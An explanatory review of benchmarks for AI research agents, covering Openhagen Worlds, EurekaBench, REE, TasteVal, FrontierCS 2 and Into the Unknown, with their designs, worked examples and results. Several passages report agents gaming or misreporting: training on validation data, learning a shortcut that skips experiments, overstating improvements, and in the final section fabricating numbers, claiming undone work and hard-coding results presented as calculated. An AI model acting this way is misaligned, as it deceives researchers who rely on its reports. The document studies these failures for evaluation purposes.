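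This suggests a different explanation for some of the "ignored" evidence in the April study. An agent may notice a result but keep its hypothesis because it fails to work out which hypothesis the result supports. When Gogleva and colleagues spelled out the comparison, nearly all the models dropped a refuted hypothesis. But they also switched hypotheses in 5 to 13 of 43 cases where the result was uninformative.

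*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) found a similar weakness in chemistry. Ten models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, had five experiments to work out which of 20 mechanisms explained a reaction. Judge models graded their written reasoning. All ten did well at updating their beliefs, but this was fairly easy because software showed them how well each mechanism fitted the data. They differed much more at designing experiments and predicting the results, and the models that were better at these tasks usually identified more mechanisms.

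Kuroki and colleagues then told nine of the models to go through each reasoning step explicitly. All nine scored higher on their predictions, but there was no clear improvement in how often they found the right mechanism. So if a benchmark gives points for good written reasoning, a model may be able to raise its score without doing better science.

Graders can avoid part of this problem by comparing what agents write with what they do. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) uses logs to link agents' statements to their actions, and needs no reference answer. It reports that only 16 to 29% of agents' claimed improvements are real.

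## Openhagen Worlds and EurekaBench: finding a mechanism by experiment

A test maker can avoid grading written reasoning by building a simulated world with a hidden rule that an agent can only find by experiment. The benchmark *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, November 2026) has 27 types of world, from puzzles about counterfeit coins to simulated chemistry. Lorup sorts them into 178 difficulty levels and tries scripted strategies on each level before accepting it. EurekaBench (October 2026) uses simulators of real systems, such as fusion plasmas, and grades an agent's explanation separately from its predictions.

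### A small world, step by step

In each Openhagen world, a program picks a hidden fact. The agent sees the goal, the experiments it may run, its budget, its earlier results and the complete scoring rule. When the agent commits to an answer, another program compares the answer with the hidden fact and scores the answer 1 or 0.

In the easiest version of the group testing world, exactly one of 32 samples is contaminated and the agent has five tests. It can pool any number of samples in one test, and the result is positive if the contaminated sample is among them. Each test has two possible results, so five tests can distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 cases. The agent must therefore halve the remaining samples with every test.

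Suppose the agent tests samples 1 to 16 and the result is negative. It then tests 17 to 24 (positive), 17 to 20 (negative), 21 and 22 together (positive), and 21 alone (negative). Only sample 22 is left, so it commits that answer and the program checks the number.

An experiment is informative if its possible results divide the remaining hypotheses evenly. If the agent starts by testing sample 1 alone, the result will be negative 31 times out of 32. That leaves 31 samples, and the four remaining tests can distinguish only 16 cases. Even if the agent makes the best possible choices from then on, its overall chance of success is 17 in 32, or 53%. An agent that tests five samples one at a time and then guesses succeeds only 19% of the time.

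Another world is about finding causes. In one instance, the agent must find the direct causes of a quantity called growth. It starts with 200 observations and can then set one variable at a time to a chosen value, up to four times. The scripted solver used three of these interventions and got these averages:

| | Growth | Humidity | Pressure | Turbidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21.9 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 21.9 |
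| Humidity set to 13.3 | 28.6 | 13.3 | 17.9 | 26.9 |
| Pressure set to 18.2 | 29.4 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 27.0 |
| Turbidity set to 27.8 | 21.3 | 8.2 | 12.1 | 27.8 |

Changing turbidity hardly affects growth, so turbidity isn't a cause. Humidity and pressure both raise growth, but humidity also raises pressure and might affect growth only in that way. In the third row, growth rises by about 1.3 for each unit of pressure. When the solver raised humidity, pressure rose by 5.5, which should raise growth by about 7.1. Growth rose by 6.7. According to the task text, any direct effect is at least 0.6 per unit, so a direct effect of humidity would have moved growth up or down by about 3 more. The difference is only 0.4, so pressure is the only direct cause.

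A standard regression on the 200 starting observations alone would have wrongly included humidity among the causes of growth, because a hidden factor affects both.

### How a level is accepted

Lorup accepts a level only if three kinds of scripted strategy meet fixed limits on 64 randomly generated instances:

| Strategy | Required success | What the limit rules out |
|---|---|---|
| A solver that tracks every hypothesis still possible and picks the best next experiment | At least 75% | Levels with too much noise, too few experiments or more than one reasonable answer |
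| The best plausible strategy without deduction, such as testing in a fixed order | At most 25% | Levels that an agent can often pass by routine or luck |
| Each gated shortcut, such as giving the right answer to a different instance | At most 35% | Levels where one particular habit can pass for skill |

The first limit helps rule out broken tasks, because the scripted solver shows that most instances are solvable with the information the agent gets. Most levels met the limits comfortably. On the core levels, the solver succeeded at least 80% of the time, while the strategies without deduction succeeded at most 19% of the time.

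The limits are approximate, because 64 instances are a fairly small sample. A strategy that solves 16 of the 64 could have a true success rate from about 16% to 37%. When Lorup repeated the check on new instances of the physics and chemistry worlds, one of 35 levels failed by a single instance.

The check also covers only the shortcuts that someone chose to include. In a world about tuning a controller, one crude shortcut solved 44 to 72% of instances in the longer campaigns, and Lorup reported it without applying the 35% limit. Even a shortcut that rarely works can affect training. On one type of question in the causes world, an agent can skip the experiments and estimate the answer from the starting observations, which works only 7 to 16% of the time. A small model skipped the experiments in 5 of 23 attempts before training on the worlds and in 19 of 24 afterward.

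Another scripted strategy runs every allowed experiment in a fixed order and leaves the analysis to the solver. It succeeds 98 to 100% of the time in a world where the agent must decide which of four mechanisms is at work, so the hard part there is interpreting the results. It succeeds only 2 to 28% of the time in a world where the agent must find a hidden rule for groups of three numbers, because the agent has to choose its experiments well. Two agents with the same overall score could therefore have different weaknesses.

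### Core levels and longer campaigns

The 92 core levels cover all 27 worlds, and most have one hidden system and one final answer. The 86 harder levels cover only 15 of the worlds. Some are single questions that need an extra step of reasoning, such as finding up to two counterfeit coins, which may cancel out on the scales if one is too heavy and the other too light. The others are campaigns, in which the agent must answer three, five or at least eight questions about the same hidden system. The agent must get every answer right, and its budget is too small to start afresh for each question. In the longest campaigns, older results disappear from view, so the agent has to save what it needs in a notebook.

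Lorup compared two models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on one instance per world at each level:

| Level | Instances | Scripted solver | GPT-6.1 Sol | Flash, maximum effort | Flash, default effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core levels of the 15 worlds | 45 | – | 45 | – | 31 |
| Harder question 1 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Harder question 2 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 7 |
| Harder question 3 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
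| Campaign, 3 stages | 14 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 6 |
| Campaign, 5 stages | 14 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| Campaign, 8 or more stages | 14 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

GPT-6.1 Sol solved every core instance and did about as well as the scripted solver on the harder single questions. It did clearly worse only in the longest campaigns. However, each row has 14 instances, so its 8 successes in those campaigns are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 33 to 79%.

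Flash's default scores are low partly because a limit of 16,384 tokens per call often cut off its reasoning. With more reasoning effort and a much higher limit, it solved 57 of the 84 harder instances, up from 32. Lorup also designed the harder levels to be difficult for Flash, so Flash looks weaker on them than it would on levels designed without it in mind.

In the longest campaigns, the main difficulty is memory. In a larger set of runs at default effort, Flash solved 100% of the three-stage group testing campaigns, 96% of the five-stage ones and 6% of the eight-stage ones. Lorup then tried longer campaigns as possible new levels. In a 20-stage coin campaign, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in one of eight attempts, while the scripted solver succeeded every time. In the first group of long campaigns, Sol had space left in the notebook in 29 of its 32 failures. When Lorup made single group testing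 questions harder by adding one or two false results, Sol still solved 7 or 8 out of 8.

This is a useful finding about long projects, but it's less clearly about discovering mechanisms. Scientists can usually look back through all of their results, and a harness could save every reading automatically. The top levels therefore partly measure how well a model copes with a restriction that many real projects wouldn't have. Lorup's company licenses the worlds to others as training material, so it benefits if they seem hard and useful.

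### How much the agent knows beforehand

In Openhagen, the task text always describes what kinds of hidden fact are possible. PhysGym varies how much the agent knows about the world before it starts. Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSGYM*, turned 97 physics problems into small simulated worlds. The agent chooses values for the inputs, sees the output, and has up to 100 experiments to find the formula that connects them. Each problem comes in four levels:

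| Level | What the task text supplies | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The physical situation, the meaning of each variable and its usual symbol | 66% | 63% | 23% |
| 2 | Meanings and symbols | 49% | 41% | 21% |
| 3 | Symbols only | 36% | 32% | 22% |
| 4 | Neutral names such as "var_1" | 31% | 28% | 12% |

These models are much weaker than current ones, but the design is still useful. At Level 1, an agent can work out the formula from the description and barely needs the experiments. At Level 4, it has to rely almost entirely on data. In its successful runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash used an average of 11 experiments at Level 1 and 21 at Level 4. Unlike ASI-Bench, which removes instructions about the method, PhysGym removes knowledge about the thing under study.

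More knowledge didn't always help. One problem is about the electric charge on a flat disc of radius *a*, at a distance *r* from the centre. The correct formula is

$$\sigma = \frac{2\varepsilon_0 E_0\, a}{\sqrt{a^2 - r^2}}$$

where *E₀* is the field strength near the centre and *ε₀* is a constant of nature. At Level 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed a different formula after 20 observations:

$$\sigma = \frac{8}{\sqrt{3}}\,\varepsilon_0 E_0 \sqrt{0.2\,\frac{r}{a} + 0.15}$$

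Chen and colleagues report that the proposed formula fitted the model's own data almost perfectly. It matches the correct formula only when *r* is a quarter or a half of *a*. Near the edge, at *r* = 0.9*a*, the correct answer is 4.6 *ε₀E₀*, but the proposed formula gives 2.7 *ε₀E₀*. The model may have tested mostly those two ratios. The error may also have looked tiny because *ε₀* is very small in standard units. At Level 4, without the familiar symbols, the same model found the correct formula after 26 observations.

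### EurekaBench: grading the explanation separately

A formula can also predict well everywhere and still leave scientists with little understanding of the mechanism. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores prediction and explanation separately. Its 26 tasks come from six fields, with ten in neuroscience and seven in astrophysics. Each starts with an observation that scientists have only partly explained. In one task, two models of a fusion reactor called ARC predict that the plasma will hold its energy equally well, but their predictions of power output differ by a factor of two. The agent has to find out why by running a plasma simulator.

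Other tasks use a simulated roundworm nervous system, a library of galaxy simulations, and a model that predicts brain scans. The agent gets four hours, one graphics processor, and up to 1,000 experiments. It hands in a written explanation, a program that makes predictions, and a log of its work.

The grading has three parts. Two judge models first check that the explanation doesn't contradict basic assumptions of the field. The agent's program then makes predictions on new data and earns points for their accuracy. Finally, the judge models answer yes-or-no questions about what the explanation reveals, 306 across all the tasks. For a task about Antarctic ice shelves, these include whether the explanation covers why ice deforms differently when squeezed and when stretched. The judges can run more experiments to see what follows from the explanation, but they can't improve it.

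The combined score is zero if the explanation contradicts any basic assumption. Otherwise it is the share of all prediction and insight points that the agent earned.

| Agent's model | Prediction | Insight | Combined score | Tasks with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 29.8% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 28.7% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 27.3% | 15 of 26 |
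| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 19.4% | 17 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.7% | 26.9% | 18.4% | 16 of 26 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.9% | 24.4% | 14.6% | 15 of 26 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.8% | 25.2% | 12.9% | 16 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 63.7% | 0 of 26 |

The best agents predicted almost as well as the human scientists' published or current solutions but were far behind on insight. These averages don't support the abstract's claim that agents surpass humans at prediction. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied on prediction but were 13 points apart on insight. When Geng and colleagues compared pairs of agents on the same task, the better predictor had the lower insight score about 40% of the time, excluding ties. If the two scores were unrelated, this would happen about half the time.

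In a task about rivers, an agent can improve its estimates without explaining anything about the river. The agent gets records of weather and river flow and must estimate 15 properties of the surrounding land, such as how fast its snow melts. Some records don't contain enough information to determine every property. Fable 5.1 and Astra both worked out that the safest guess is then the middle of the allowed range, and Astra cut its average error from 0.189 to 0.134 by moving its estimates towards the middle. Fable 5.1's submission also explained which properties can be inferred from the flow and under what conditions, which is more useful to a hydrologist.

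### How large is the gap in insight?

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between agents and humans. The insight questions draw partly on what human scientists had already found, so the human solutions were bound to do well. An agent that discovered something else interesting would get no credit unless the discovery also answered one of the questions. The agents also had only four hours, while the human solutions are the current state of research on each problem.

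Other problems probably make the agents look better than they are. Experts who reviewed some of the submissions thought the judge models were too generous. The judges also did part of the agents' work by working out the implications of each explanation. When they gave credit only for insights that the agent had stated and deliberately tested, Fable 5.1's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. Two of the seven models tested, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were also the judges.

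The gap between an agent's prediction score and its insight score isn't very informative by itself, because the two scales measure different things and 47% on one isn't equivalent to 47% on the other. Agents with equal prediction scores can differ greatly on insight, which is better evidence.

Part of the difficulty may be knowing what is worth explaining. When Geng and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 the insight questions in advance on two tasks, the insight part of its combined score rose by 32.5 percentage points on a roundworm task and 15.8 on the fusion task. Supplying the questions makes the tasks less realistic, since a scientist facing a puzzling observation doesn't have a list of the right questions, but the gains show that the agent could find more than it had found on its own.

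The experts also found cases where an agent identified a problem but didn't follow it up. In the fusion task, Fable 5.1 identified that one effect might come from a numerical setting in the simulator. It could have tested this by changing the setting, but didn't. A fusion expert thought its submission was the best of those they had reviewed, but closer to the work of a master's student than to that of a researcher.

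### Can an agent discover anything in a simulated world?

A simulated world contains only the laws its makers put in, and this is a serious limit on Openhagen. The agent knows that exactly one sample is contaminated, or that every causal effect is linear, so it only has to find the right answer within a known set of possibilities, while scientists often have to work out what the possibilities are. Lorup accepts that the classic puzzles test experimental reasoning and not knowledge of a scientific field.

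In exchange, the test maker knows the truth and doesn't need a judge model to check answers. A program can create new instances as needed, which avoids much of the usual trade-off between solved and unsolved problems. The scripted solver also provides a measured standard, so an agent's failure is much more likely to be its own fault.

The objection is weaker for EurekaBench. The plasma simulator's developers put in the equations but didn't work out all of their consequences, so an agent could discover something they didn't know. But it may discover something about the software instead of nature. For example, GPT-6 Astra gave the brain-scan model two 40-second sounds that were identical for the first 25 seconds. The predicted brain responses differed in the first 10 seconds, so the brain-scan model must have been using the later part of the sound. The experiment was well designed and its result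 was clear, but as Astra noted, it doesn't show that a brain can anticipate the sound.

EurekaBench also has no scripted solver to show that an agent can find each mechanism with the tools it gets. One task is about how roundworms choose which way to turn after moving backwards. In real worms, the direction doesn't depend on how long they reversed. But in the circuit that Astra simulated, a reversal signal lasting 5.17 seconds instead of 5 flipped the sign of the turning signal. If the simulator behaves this way under all of its settings, no experiment in it could explain what the real worm does, and the agent would lose points for a flaw in the simulator.

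## REE: beating an expert solution when the method is left open

EurekaBench needs judge models because its agents have to explain a mechanism. Other research problems only require a better result, such as a more accurate forecast or a faster simulation, which a program can measure with a single number. The Research Entrance Exam (REE), released in November 2026, has 100 problems of this kind from 23 scientific domains. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) reports that two agents beat an established expert solution on more than 80% of them.

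Every problem comes from active research, and experts in the field reviewed each one. The agent starts with a working program and has up to 12 hours to improve it by any method. This makes the problems semi-open, like those at ASI-Bench's B3 level, except that the agent can beat the expert solution.

### Putting different problems on one scale

One problem may measure errors in degrees and another may measure time in seconds, so a benchmark needs a common scale to combine them. Xuan places each agent's result on a scale relative to the expert solution, evaluated under comparable conditions. TasteVal, a benchmark of AI research tasks from October 2026, has a simple version of such a scale. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, calculate

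$$s = \frac{y_{\text{agent}} - y_{\text{naive}}}{y_{\text{expert}} - y_{\text{naive}}}$$

where each *y* is a result on the task's own measure, and the naive result comes from a deliberately weak solution. The weak solution scores 0 and the expert's scores 1.

Suppose the task is to forecast river levels. The weak program is wrong by 20 cm on average and the expert's by 12 cm. In the first hour, the agent replaces the forecasting model with a better one and cuts the error to 16 cm, which gives *s* = (16 − 20)/(12 − 20) = 0.5. It then adds rainfall data from upstream, which cuts the error to 11.6 cm and gives a score of 1.05, just ahead of the expert. Averaging the forecasts of several models lowers the error to 10 cm and raises the score to 1.25.

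The score depends heavily on the gap between the weak solution and the expert's. If the expert's error had been 19 cm, the same final program would have scored 10. A few problems where the expert barely beats the weak solution could therefore dominate an average. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this effect by using a geometric mean, which turns scores of 1.25 and 10 into about 3.5, where an ordinary average would give 5.6. Counting the problems on which the agent beats the expert avoids the issue, but it gives a tiny win as much weight as a large one.

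### What the agents achieved

Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of REE's problems and GPT-6.1 Sol on 81%, with wins in all five broad scientific areas the test covers. The difference between them could easily be due to chance. Even if Opus won on every problem Sol won and five more, two equally good agents would produce a split that uneven about 6% of the time. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports that the other two agents, which ran on GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7, also beat the expert on some problems.

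On average, Opus and Sol beat the expert solution within two hours. The models' best solutions mostly adapted or combined methods already used in the field, as the agent does in the river example.

Agents were much less successful on a similar test earlier in the year. *ResearchGym* (2026), published in February, gave agents the starting code for AI research problems and compared their results with those of the original papers. One run beat a paper's own solution. But on many tasks, even the best of three runs scored below a baseline method included in the starting files. The two tests used different tasks and models, so the difference in results doesn't measure how fast agents improved.

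### What a score gives the agent

A score makes a semi-open problem much easier because the agent learns something from every attempt. Suppose a forecasting program involves ten choices with three options each, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible programs. Without a score, an agent has to pick one by judgment. With a score, it can find the best program in 21 runs if the choices affect the result independently, by testing the starting program and then the two alternatives for each choice. Real choices interact, so the search takes longer, but the agent still loses only the time it spends testing each bad idea.

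In EarthLink's semi-open task, by contrast, the agent narrowed the range of projected warming in Africa but couldn't rerun its analysis with a different method and see whether the projection had become more accurate.

Repeated attempts can also inflate the score. If an agent tries 100 equally good programs and the score includes some random error, the highest-scoring one will look better than it is by about 2.5 times the typical error. An agent may also raise the score without solving the problem, for example by training its program on the data it is supposed to predict.

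Hidden tests are the usual defence, and EconoTimes reports that REE used them for its final scores. They show whether an improvement carries over to new data, but they can't correct a poor choice of measure. A river forecasting program could reduce its average error by predicting ordinary days very well while missing every flood, and a hidden test with the same measure would still give it a better score.

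Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI auditor read the complete logs of every run and flag submissions that had broken the task's rules. They confirmed each case by hand before discarding it. The most common violation was training on the validation set, the data used to score the agent during the run. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from the strongest models, including Opus 5.5. However, the auditor also ran on Opus 5.5, so it may have missed tricks that the model doesn't recognise as cheating.

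### Better than which expert?

An agent that beats the expert solution on REE has not necessarily outperformed the expert who wrote it. Scientists often stop improving a method once it is good enough for their purpose, and they may also want it to be simple or easy to explain. The agent spends up to 12 hours improving a single score. An expert given the same time, starting program and scoring metric might also beat many of the established solutions.

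Trials with human experts would show how hard REE is. In *RE-Bench* (2025), an older test of AI research skills, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at seven machine-learning tasks, and only 24% of the attempts matched or beat the reference solutions. A success rate of 86% on REE would put Opus far ahead of experts if they also succeeded 24% of the time, but roughly level with them if they succeeded 90% of the time.

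TasteVal compares AI models with human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks under the same limits as the models, with 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor within 120 hours overall. The experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

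The test is meant to isolate the choice of experiments from coding skill. The expert or model being tested describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always running on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$M = \frac{\text{computing time the expert needs}}{\text{computing time the model needs}}$$

Both times are how long it took to reach the worse of the two final scores. If the expert used all 40 hours and the model reached the expert's final score after 20, the multiplier is 2.

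Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the results vary greatly between them. The comparison is strict in that it sets the model's average over six runs against the best expert attempt at each task. Opus cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Separating the two roles could have held the models back, because they never saw the code, so Jaffe and Sherburn also ran Opus 4.8 in both roles. Its multiplier was 0.80, almost the same as the 0.84 it got with a separate coding agent.

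The best experts were more careful about random variation than Claude Fable 5.1. They first measured how much a result changed when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake random variation for a real improvement.

TasteVal provides a human comparison for REE's finding about known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model with web access classify 540 final submissions from 18 models by how original they were. Some only tuned an existing recipe, some combined published methods, and some changed the structure of a published method, but none contained a new component. The experts' submissions didn't either. Of those, 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined methods and 8% changed a method's structure. So agents that mostly combine known methods aren't necessarily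 less original than people working on the same kind of task. A fixed budget and a clear score probably encourage both agents and people to start with what already works.

### FrontierCS 2: rebuilding a paper's contribution

In *FrontierCS 2* (October 2026), Mang, Zheng and colleagues took the code behind published computer science papers and deleted the part that contained each paper's main contribution. The agent has five hours to write a replacement that beats the original. The 48 tasks cover 13 areas, including databases, cryptography and robotics. One task is instead an original code-breaking challenge with no deleted code.

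The agent can submit its code at any time and gets a score on a set of development tests. It has no internet access and never sees the original code or the final tests. At the end, it chooses one version, which must beat the original on every measure in every final test.

One task is based on SVG-EAR, a method for speeding up AI video generators. Most of their running time goes to attention, a calculation that relates every small piece of a video to every other piece. SVG-EAR groups similar pieces into clusters and estimates many of the relationships from cluster averages. It calculates exactly only the parts where the estimates would be most wrong. Mang and colleagues deleted the routines that average the clusters, choose which parts to calculate exactly, and combine the exact results with the estimates.

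To pass, the agent's version must take no more than 96% of the original's time on each video. Three measures of image quality must also stay close to the original's. One of them may worsen by at most 0.25 decibels, which allows the average squared error of the pixels to grow by about 6%.

No agent passed this task. GPT-6 Astra came closest by measuring the estimation error directly every few steps, whereas the original code predicts it. Astra's version was faster on every video and, on average, closer to the result of the full calculation. It failed because the image quality was too low on two videos.

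Opus 5.5 had the highest pass rate in October, passing 28 of 48 tasks (58%). None of the other 11 agents passed half, and on 16 of the tasks, no run passed. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December two of Google's Gemini 4 models had each passed 26. The gap is too small to rank them behind Opus with any confidence, since 28 passes out of 48 are consistent with a true pass rate of about 44% to 71%.

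Some of the 16 tasks may be impossible. The deleted code proves that a working solution exists, but the agent has to beat that code, and nobody has shown that a better solution exists for every task.

Opus's 58% here and 86% on REE are not directly comparable because the fields, time limits and definitions of success differ. In FrontierCS 2, most runs with a higher combined score than the original still failed on at least one measure or test, so counting only the combined score would make the agents look much better.

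### What the score leaves out

A high score also doesn't show which work is most interesting. One FrontierCS 2 task involves private lookups, in which someone retrieves an entry from a database without the server learning which one. The person's computer keeps a summary of the database, divided into groups, and has to update it after each lookup. In the original design, every reply includes a value for each group. The computer needs only one of these values, but requesting it alone would reveal the previous lookup.

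The model Muse Wonder 1.0 replaced all of these values with two checksums. This works because the computer knows the only two groups in which its own values can differ from the server's. Suppose they are groups 3 and 7, and the differences are *a* and *b*. The server sends the sum of all its values, and a second sum in which it has multiplied each value by its group number. The computer subtracts the same two sums for its own values and gets, say,

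$$a + b = 5, \qquad 3a + 7b = 23$$

so *a* = 3 and *b* = 2. Two numbers are enough, however many groups there are. The real version uses a technique from disk arrays that can recover the contents of two failed disks.

This made the lookups much smaller than in any other passing run, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a far smaller reduction. Mang and colleagues noticed the idea only when they read the code. In another task, Opus 5.5's circuit design ranked first for its speed, although it was among the largest, because the score didn't count size.

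### Measuring difficulty from the results

FrontierCS 2 has no difficulty levels set in advance. Mang and colleagues estimate each task's difficulty from how the agents did, using a statistical model that puts agents and tasks on the same scale. In simplified form, the chance that an agent of strength *θ* beats the original on a measure of difficulty *β* is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

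The chance is 50% when the agent's strength equals the difficulty, and about 73% when its strength is one unit higher. A task's overall difficulty is the strength at which an agent would pass it half the time. The strongest agent would pass a task of median difficulty about half the time.

This avoids the guesswork in labels such as "medium" and "hard", but it needs a lot of data. Each agent attempted each task only once, so the model can't separate a lucky run from a task that suits the agent. The two effects combined are large enough that a run one standard deviation better than expected has nearly eight times the usual odds of beating the original on a given measure, which would raise a 50% chance to about 88%. Mang and colleagues consider the estimates for individual tasks too uncertain to rank the tasks.

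### When agents have to make their own score

Many research problems have no score, including the follow-up studies in *Into the Unknown*. FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, is an intermediate case. It has a hidden evaluation, but the agent has to decide how to measure progress and how far to trust its measurements. The agent gets 12 hours and powerful graphics processors for each of 25 machine-learning problems. One is to train a language model without backpropagation, the standard way of working out how to adjust a neural network.

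According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), none of the five models tested reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any problem. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 0.523 on the benchmark's normalised scale. Opus 5.5, which beat most of REE's expert solutions in the same amount of time, came second.

The missing score may explain the difference, but the problems may also be harder, and the high-performance level may be a higher bar than REE's expert solutions. TasteVal provides a better-controlled comparison, because Jaffe and Sherburn made second versions of four tasks in which the model gets no validation data and doesn't know how the final score works. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, but both models lost about half or more of their efficiency.

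Both models responded by making their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that might resemble the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that part often predicted the final result poorly.

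## Into the Unknown: follow-up papers on unsolved questions

Into the Unknown, released in October 2026, tests research agents by having them write whole papers on unsolved scientific questions. Ten scientists, nearly all connected with US national laboratories such as Los Alamos and Sandia, contributed 15 of their own papers. For each paper, they proposed a follow-up study and set the conditions a successful one must meet. Lee and colleagues gave all 15 follow-ups to nine agents. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check on whether readers could trust the reported work.

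The problems cover fields from quantum computing to materials science, and an agent can do all of the work on a computer. In some, the goal is a better method, such as one that reconstructs a function from fewer measurements. About half are exploratory. In one of these, the agent must find where a theory of how laser beams exchange energy in a plasma stops working, and decide for itself which simulations would show that.

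### What the agent gets and hands in

The agent gets the original paper with its code and data, and a task text that describes the research direction, what must stay the same as in the original study and what the agent may change. The text also lists the conditions for success, the files to hand in and rules of conduct. One rule is that every number in the agent's paper must match an entry in the logs. The graders use no hidden conditions, so an agent can't fail by guessing wrongly what they want.

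Agents had web access and no time limit. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists how much computing power each problem needed, and gave six of the problems eight high-end graphics processors each. Agents in early trials often stopped before finishing, so whenever an agent ended its session, the team restarted it to review its own work, for up to five rounds. A paper took about 14 hours on average. Each agent submitted its paper, code and logs.

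The scientists wrote two or three sentences about each direction, plus any special constraints. Claude Opus 5 expanded these into a full task text and rubrics, which the scientists then corrected with a total of 112 edits.

### A problem about simulating metals

One problem builds on a 2018 paper by Mitchell Wood and Aidan Thompson about SNAP, a method for simulating metals. Quantum calculations of the forces between atoms are accurate but slow, so SNAP learns to imitate them from examples. It first describes the surroundings of atom *i* with a list of numbers *Bᵢ*, called a descriptor, and then calculates the atom's energy with a simple formula:

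$$E_i = \beta \cdot B_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\, B_i^{T} \alpha\, B_i$$

The coefficients *β* and *α* come from fitting the formula to the quantum results. People designed SNAP's descriptor by hand. In the follow-up, the agent must develop one that a computer learns from data, keep the form of the energy formula, and compare the result with its own implementation of SNAP:

| Test | Minimum | Full success |
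|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on tantalum | Energy and force errors no larger than SNAP's | – |
| Data efficiency | Results for training sets from 5% to 95% of the data, in steps of 5%, with 10 random samples at each size | Match SNAP's full-data energy error with at most half the data on the more complex configurations, such as liquids and surfaces |
| Other metals | Repeat the comparison on molybdenum, niobium or rhenium | A similar saving in data on all three |

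The data efficiency test alone takes 19 × 10 = 190 fits per method. Rhenium is the hardest of the other metals because its atoms form a different crystal structure. Opus 5's draft of this table also had conditions on speed and on whether the energy stays the same when the atoms rotate, but the scientist deleted both.

Suppose SNAP has an error of 6 units with all the data, and a learned descriptor has an error of 7 with half the data, 6 with 60% and 5 with all of it. The descriptor would clearly improve on SNAP but would miss the target for full success, because it needs 60% of the data to match SNAP's error.

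GPT-5.6 Sol's method beat SNAP when it trained on 80% of the data and predicted the rest, but did worse when fitted to the full dataset. After many attempts to improve the method, the agent acknowledged that it also missed the data efficiency target and did worse than SNAP on all three other metals, and wrote the paper around these results. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to backtrack, since the agent could have started again with a different kind of descriptor. But nobody knows whether any descriptor meets the target, and at some point a human researcher would also have written up the negative result.

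### How the papers did

Lee and colleagues turned the conditions into two rubrics for each problem. The direction rubric covers the required files and the scientist's conditions for success. The integrity rubric covers faults that would make the paper untrustworthy whatever it reported, such as numbers that don't match the logs. GPT-6 Astra, the judge model, graded every paper four times, and an item passed if it passed in at least three gradings. A paper counted as valid only if it passed every item on both rubrics.

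| Agent's model | Integrity items passed | Direction items passed | Papers passing every integrity item | Papers passing at least 90% of the success items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 |
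| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 |

Agents most often fell short on record-keeping, which has little to do with scientific ability. In 128 of the 135 papers, some required files or records were missing or inadequate, such as a log of each training run or a plan timestamped before the experiments. Agents also often departed from the required methods (120 papers), explained their results poorly (104) or missed a scientific target (83). They did better on literature and originality, where 63 papers fell short. Only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, passed the integrity check and included everything required.

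Longer runs weren't better. When Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent, the time taken had no clear relationship with the score.

### Carelessness and fabrication

Of the 114 papers that failed the integrity check, 90 didn't match their own code, 85 reported numbers that the recorded evidence contradicted, and 68 claimed work the agent hadn't done. Many had several of these faults. In two papers, the agent had typed results into the code and presented them as calculated.

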